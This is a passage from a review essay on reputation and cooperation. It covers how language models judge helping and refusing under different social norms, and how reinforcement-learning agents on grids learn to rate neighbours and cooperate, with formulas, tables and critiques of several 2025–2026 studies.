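Agents can also disagree because they judge by different norms. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models 43,200 descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help, and asked whether that person deserved a good or bad reputation. With one exception, the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing to help them, but they differed over how to treat bad people.

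Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing. They approved of helping a bad person but differed on whether refusing to help one was acceptable. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. The gender and cultural background suggested by people's names also influenced nearly all the models, and the situation influenced them even more. The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may judge differently.

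Pires, Samson and colleagues then simulated 100 imitators who used the models' norms. With public ratings at b/c = 5, cooperation was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing and 51% under image scoring. Of the models' norms compared, Llama 3.3 70B's produced the most cooperation when ratings were public, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, supported moderate cooperation whether ratings were public or private. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about the donor.

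In each simulation, everyone used the same model's norm. If people consulted different models, they would have another source of disagreement. A judge that uses image scoring and one that uses stern judging reach opposite verdicts on every act towards a bad partner. If one partner in ten is bad, they disagree about 10% of acts even when neither makes a mistake. That is twice the error rate in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations.

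Gossip could reduce these disagreements, but they would return with every new round of judgements. Giving all the agents the same norm would remove their cause. Instructions might help, but they can move agents towards the wrong norm. When Pires, Samson and colleagues told four of the models to judge in a way that would maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, which is a poor choice when ratings are public.

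## Large populations in which agents meet only their neighbours

Agents on a square grid do not need more gossip as the population grows, because each plays only with the agents above, below, left and right of it. An agent has four partners whether the grid holds 400 agents or 40,000. Opposite edges are usually joined, so agents at the border also have four neighbours.

An agent on a grid of 400 meets each of its four neighbours at every step and has only them to rate. If agents were paired at random from the whole population, it would meet any one partner about once in 399 encounters and have 399 agents to rate. A larger grid therefore avoids most of the difficulties of a large population. Only the distances between agents grow. The two agents farthest apart are 20 links from each other on a 20-by-20 grid and 200 on a 200-by-200 grid, so changes take longer to spread.

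Agents on a grid meet only their neighbours, so high cooperation among thousands of them is weak evidence that thousands of agents who mix freely would also cooperate. Grid experiments are more useful for studying how the number of partners affects cooperation.

### How LR2 agents rate and reward one another

In LR2 ("Learning with Reputation Reward"), agents learn to rate their neighbours, and the ratings change how much of its payoff each agent learns from. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested LR2 with 400 agents on a grid.

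Each agent trains two neural networks with PPO. The dilemma policy observes the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours, then chooses one action to play against all four. The evaluation policy observes the neighbours' actions and gives each neighbour a rating from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation, P, is a running average of the ratings it receives. Its reward is

$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{env}} + (1-\beta)\,P\, r_{\text{env}} = [\beta + (1-\beta)P]\; r_{\text{env}}$$

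where r_env is its total payoff from the four games and β is the share of that payoff that counts whatever its reputation. At β = 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 1 learns from its full payoff, and an agent with a reputation of 0 learns from half of it.

The evaluation policy learns from the later effects of its ratings. After the neighbours adjust their behaviour, the agent plays again and compares what it earns from each neighbour with its average over all four. It is also penalised for disagreeing with the other agents that rate the same neighbour. The published formula sums the four differences from the average, which always gives zero, so the method presumably uses them one at a time.

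### Cooperation in clusters

Ren and colleagues set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. With T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, the game is a two-sided donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11. With T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, the ratio is 4.3, close to the usual 5.

After 200,000 steps, LR2 agents cooperated 100% of the time in the easier game and 98% in the harder one. Agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions never cooperated in either game. LR2 agents also cooperated at least 99% of the time in stag hunts and in snowdrift games, where cooperating is the best reply to a defector.

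In a game with T = 1.33 and S = −0.33, cooperation fell at first and then rose. Defectors spread while the agents were still learning to rate one another accurately, but some cooperators survived in compact clusters, where most of their neighbours also cooperated. Once the agents had learned to give defectors ratings near zero, these clusters grew and the areas of defection broke up.

### Does a good reputation make exploitation worse?

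Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, object that LR2's reward can discourage cooperation. They developed COOPER, which did better than LR2 in their tests. When a cooperator meets a defector, its payoff is negative, and a good reputation makes that negative reward larger. Their comparison with ten randomly paired agents used b = 0.5, c = 0.1 and β = 0.5, which gives these rewards:

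| Agent's action | Partner's action | Payoff | Reward at reputation 0 | Reward at reputation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Defects | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic supports the objection, because an exploited agent with a reputation of 1 loses twice as much as one with a reputation of 0. But the larger loss is only the ordinary cost of helping, so LR2 never makes being exploited worse than it is in the game itself. A good reputation also doubles the reward for mutual cooperation, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

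At any fixed reputation, defection earns more than cooperation. LR2 can therefore encourage cooperation only if reputation changes with behaviour. Suppose cooperators have a reputation of 1, defectors have a reputation of 0, and a share x of an agent's partners cooperate. Cooperating then earns 0.5x − 0.1 and defecting earns 0.25x, so cooperation earns more only when x is above 40%. If every partner defects, a cooperator loses 0.1 and a defector loses nothing, because a payoff of zero multiplied by any reputation is still zero.

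Wu and Silva's reward partly avoids this trap because it adds reputation to the payoff. When everyone else defects, a defector in their game earns 1, and a habitual cooperator earns 0 plus a bonus that approaches 1, so cooperating earns about as much as defecting.

The same calculation helps to explain LR2's results on the grid. The next table assumes S = −0.33, the value in Ren and colleagues' main experiments with these values of T. It compares the number of cooperating neighbours an agent needs with the cooperation rate they measured:

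| β | Neighbours needed, T = 1.30 | Cooperation, T = 1.30 | Neighbours needed, T = 1.37 | Cooperation, T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 98% | 3 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 82% | 3 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 15% | 4 | 0% |

A cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster has three cooperating neighbours. At β = 0.7, an agent with three cooperating neighbours does better by defecting, so the cluster shrinks. At β = 0.5, clusters can survive even if cooperation across the whole population falls below the threshold.

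Song and colleagues are therefore right that LR2 can discourage cooperation before agents have learned to rate one another, but the grid results show that agents often get past this stage. It is unclear why LR2 did worse in Song and colleagues' test. Random pairing alone probably does not explain it, because Ren and colleagues also tested LR2 agents that mixed freely, and those agents cooperated almost all the time.

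### More partners or more agents

In that test, Ren and colleagues varied the number of partners per step. All their experiments used 400 agents, so population size stayed the same. The ranges cover four games with T from 1.30 to 1.37:

| Partners per step | Cooperation on a grid | Cooperation with free mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 99% |
| 3 | 65–97% | – |
| 4 | 15–82% | 98–99% |
| 8 | 0–1% | 0% |

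Doubling the number of partners from four to eight ended cooperation in both settings, even though the population size did not change. One possible reason is that each rater then gives an eighth of a partner's new ratings instead of a quarter, and so gets weaker feedback on how to rate.

Cooperation also does not require clusters. Freely mixing agents cannot form them, yet with four partners they cooperated more than agents on the grid. The threshold calculation does not explain this. The grid results for four neighbours match those for β = 0.6, where at least 60% of partners must cooperate, but only half the agents start as cooperators. The calculation ignores future rewards and any response to other agents' reputations, either of which could explain the discrepancy.

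The number of partners also affects cooperation when agents have no reputations. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 Q-learners on a 50-by-50 grid and gave each between 1 and 12 neighbours. Each learner observed how many of its neighbours had cooperated. Cooperation peaked at three neighbours and then declined.

Learners with one neighbour settled on defection, but those with twelve kept switching actions, in 14% of steps, although they explored only 1% of the time. Having more neighbours also means having more situations to learn about, so a Q-table has 8 entries for three neighbours and 26 for twelve. COOPER agents cooperated most on scale-free networks, but in Ku and colleagues' experiment the hubs of such networks hardly cooperated at all.

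### Two outcomes from different starting states

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, studied 10,000 Q-learners on a 100-by-100 grid. An agent's reputation rises by a fixed step when it cooperates and falls by the same step when it defects, within the range from 0 to 1. The average reputation of its neighbours, written R̄ here, determines how much it cares about their payoffs:

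$$\text{reward} = (1-\bar{R}) \times \text{own payoff} + \bar{R} \times \text{neighbours' average payoff}$$

Cooperating costs d (b in the original) and gives each neighbour 1 + d per game. Payoffs are averages over four games, so one agent's cooperation raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + d)/4. Ignoring future rewards, cooperation is worthwhile when

$$\bar{R}\,\frac{1+d}{4} > (1-\bar{R})\,d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar{R} > \frac{4d}{1+5d}$$

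At d = 0.47, neighbours need an average reputation above 0.56. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, at least three of the four neighbours must be cooperators.

Everyone could learn to cooperate when d was 0.42 or less, which corresponds to a benefit-to-cost ratio of at least 3.4. Between about 0.45 and 0.47, the outcome depended on the random starting state. At 0.47, some runs reached about 80% cooperation and others ended in almost complete defection. In the successful runs, cooperation first collapsed, but a few cooperating clusters survived and later spread, whereas in the failed runs every cluster disappeared.

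Grid size could matter, although Zhao and colleagues do not report a test of it. A larger grid has more places where a cluster can survive by chance, and one may be enough. Suppose half the runs on a 100-by-100 grid produce such a cluster, and separate areas of the grid behave independently. Then about 16% of runs on a 50-by-50 grid would produce one, compared with 94% on a 200-by-200 grid. In a freely mixing population, by contrast, a larger N makes it harder to escape defection by chance. The effect of size measured on a grid could therefore be the opposite of its effect in a freely mixing population.

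Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, simulated 40,000 Q-learners on a 200-by-200 grid and found that enlarging the grid did not change the long-run results. This would be expected if most of a large grid behaves like many smaller grids side by side. The test started from an already large population, so it does not show what happens with tens of agents.

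In Li and colleagues' model, agents explored less when their reputation was above their neighbours' average and more when it was below. Each agent's reward was a weighted average of its payoff and reputation. When reputation had a weight of 0.6, the agents formed a stable checkerboard of alternating cooperators and defectors. Li and colleagues report a cooperation rate of about 60% for this pattern, although their counts of neighbouring pairs imply about 50%.

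About 97% of a cooperator's neighbours in the checkerboard defected. The cooperators received almost no help and kept cooperating mainly because their reward included their reputation. When Li and colleagues compared immediate rewards, cooperating was better than defecting only if none of an agent's neighbours cooperated. This is nearly the opposite of reciprocity, so a high cooperation rate on a grid does not necessarily mean that agents are helping one another.

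### Reputation as information and reputation as reward

A learning agent can use reputation as information for choosing an action, while its reward remains the game's payoff. A good reputation then has value only if other agents respond to it. Reputation can also be part of the reward. In that case, the designer makes cooperation more attractive directly, and agents may cooperate even if nobody treats reputable partners differently. Only experiments that use reputation purely as information test whether a norm can sustain cooperation by itself.

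In Zhao and colleagues' model, reputation changes the reward, although they describe it as information that shapes learning. When agents choose an action, they observe only the number of cooperators around them, not reputations. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, also use reputation in the reward, which is a weighted average of reputation and payoff. Cooperation generally rose with the weight on reputation, as expected, because at full weight agents are rewarded only for their reputation, which rises whenever they cooperate.

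When Li and colleagues let reputation affect only exploration, cooperation was still higher if agents with low reputations explored more. This result isolates a useful effect on learning, but it does not test a norm either, because the agents did not respond to their partners' reputations.

LR2 depends heavily on its modified reward. Ren and colleagues replaced some LR2 agents with agents that put the game's payoffs ahead of reputation. At T = 1.30, replacing 10% of the population cut cooperation from 82% to 35%, and replacing 30% ended it. Ren and colleagues call the replacements adversarial, but ordinary Q-learners also maximise game payoffs.

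The learned ratings may contribute less than the reward. When Ren and colleagues replaced them with fixed norms, image scoring produced 80% cooperation at T = 1.30 and 11% at T = 1.37, close to LR2's 82% and 15% at β = 0.6. Simple standing produced 52% and 37%, more than LR2 in the harder game (T = 1.37). Shunning produced at most 3%, and stern judging produced none. Agents on this grid must treat all their neighbours alike, so they cannot help good neighbours while refusing bad ones, as stern judging requires.

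Ren and colleagues also tested reputation purely as information, by setting β = 1. The agents still learned to rate one another and could see the ratings, but their only reward was their game payoff. They cooperated 95% of the time at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11 and never at 4.3. Learned ratings can therefore support cooperation without a modified reward when the ratio is high enough. However, Ren and colleagues report this version only on the grid, where agents meet the same four partners at every step and can retaliate directly. Their 400 freely mixing agents all had the modified reward, so it is unclear whether the ratings alone would sustain cooperation among them.
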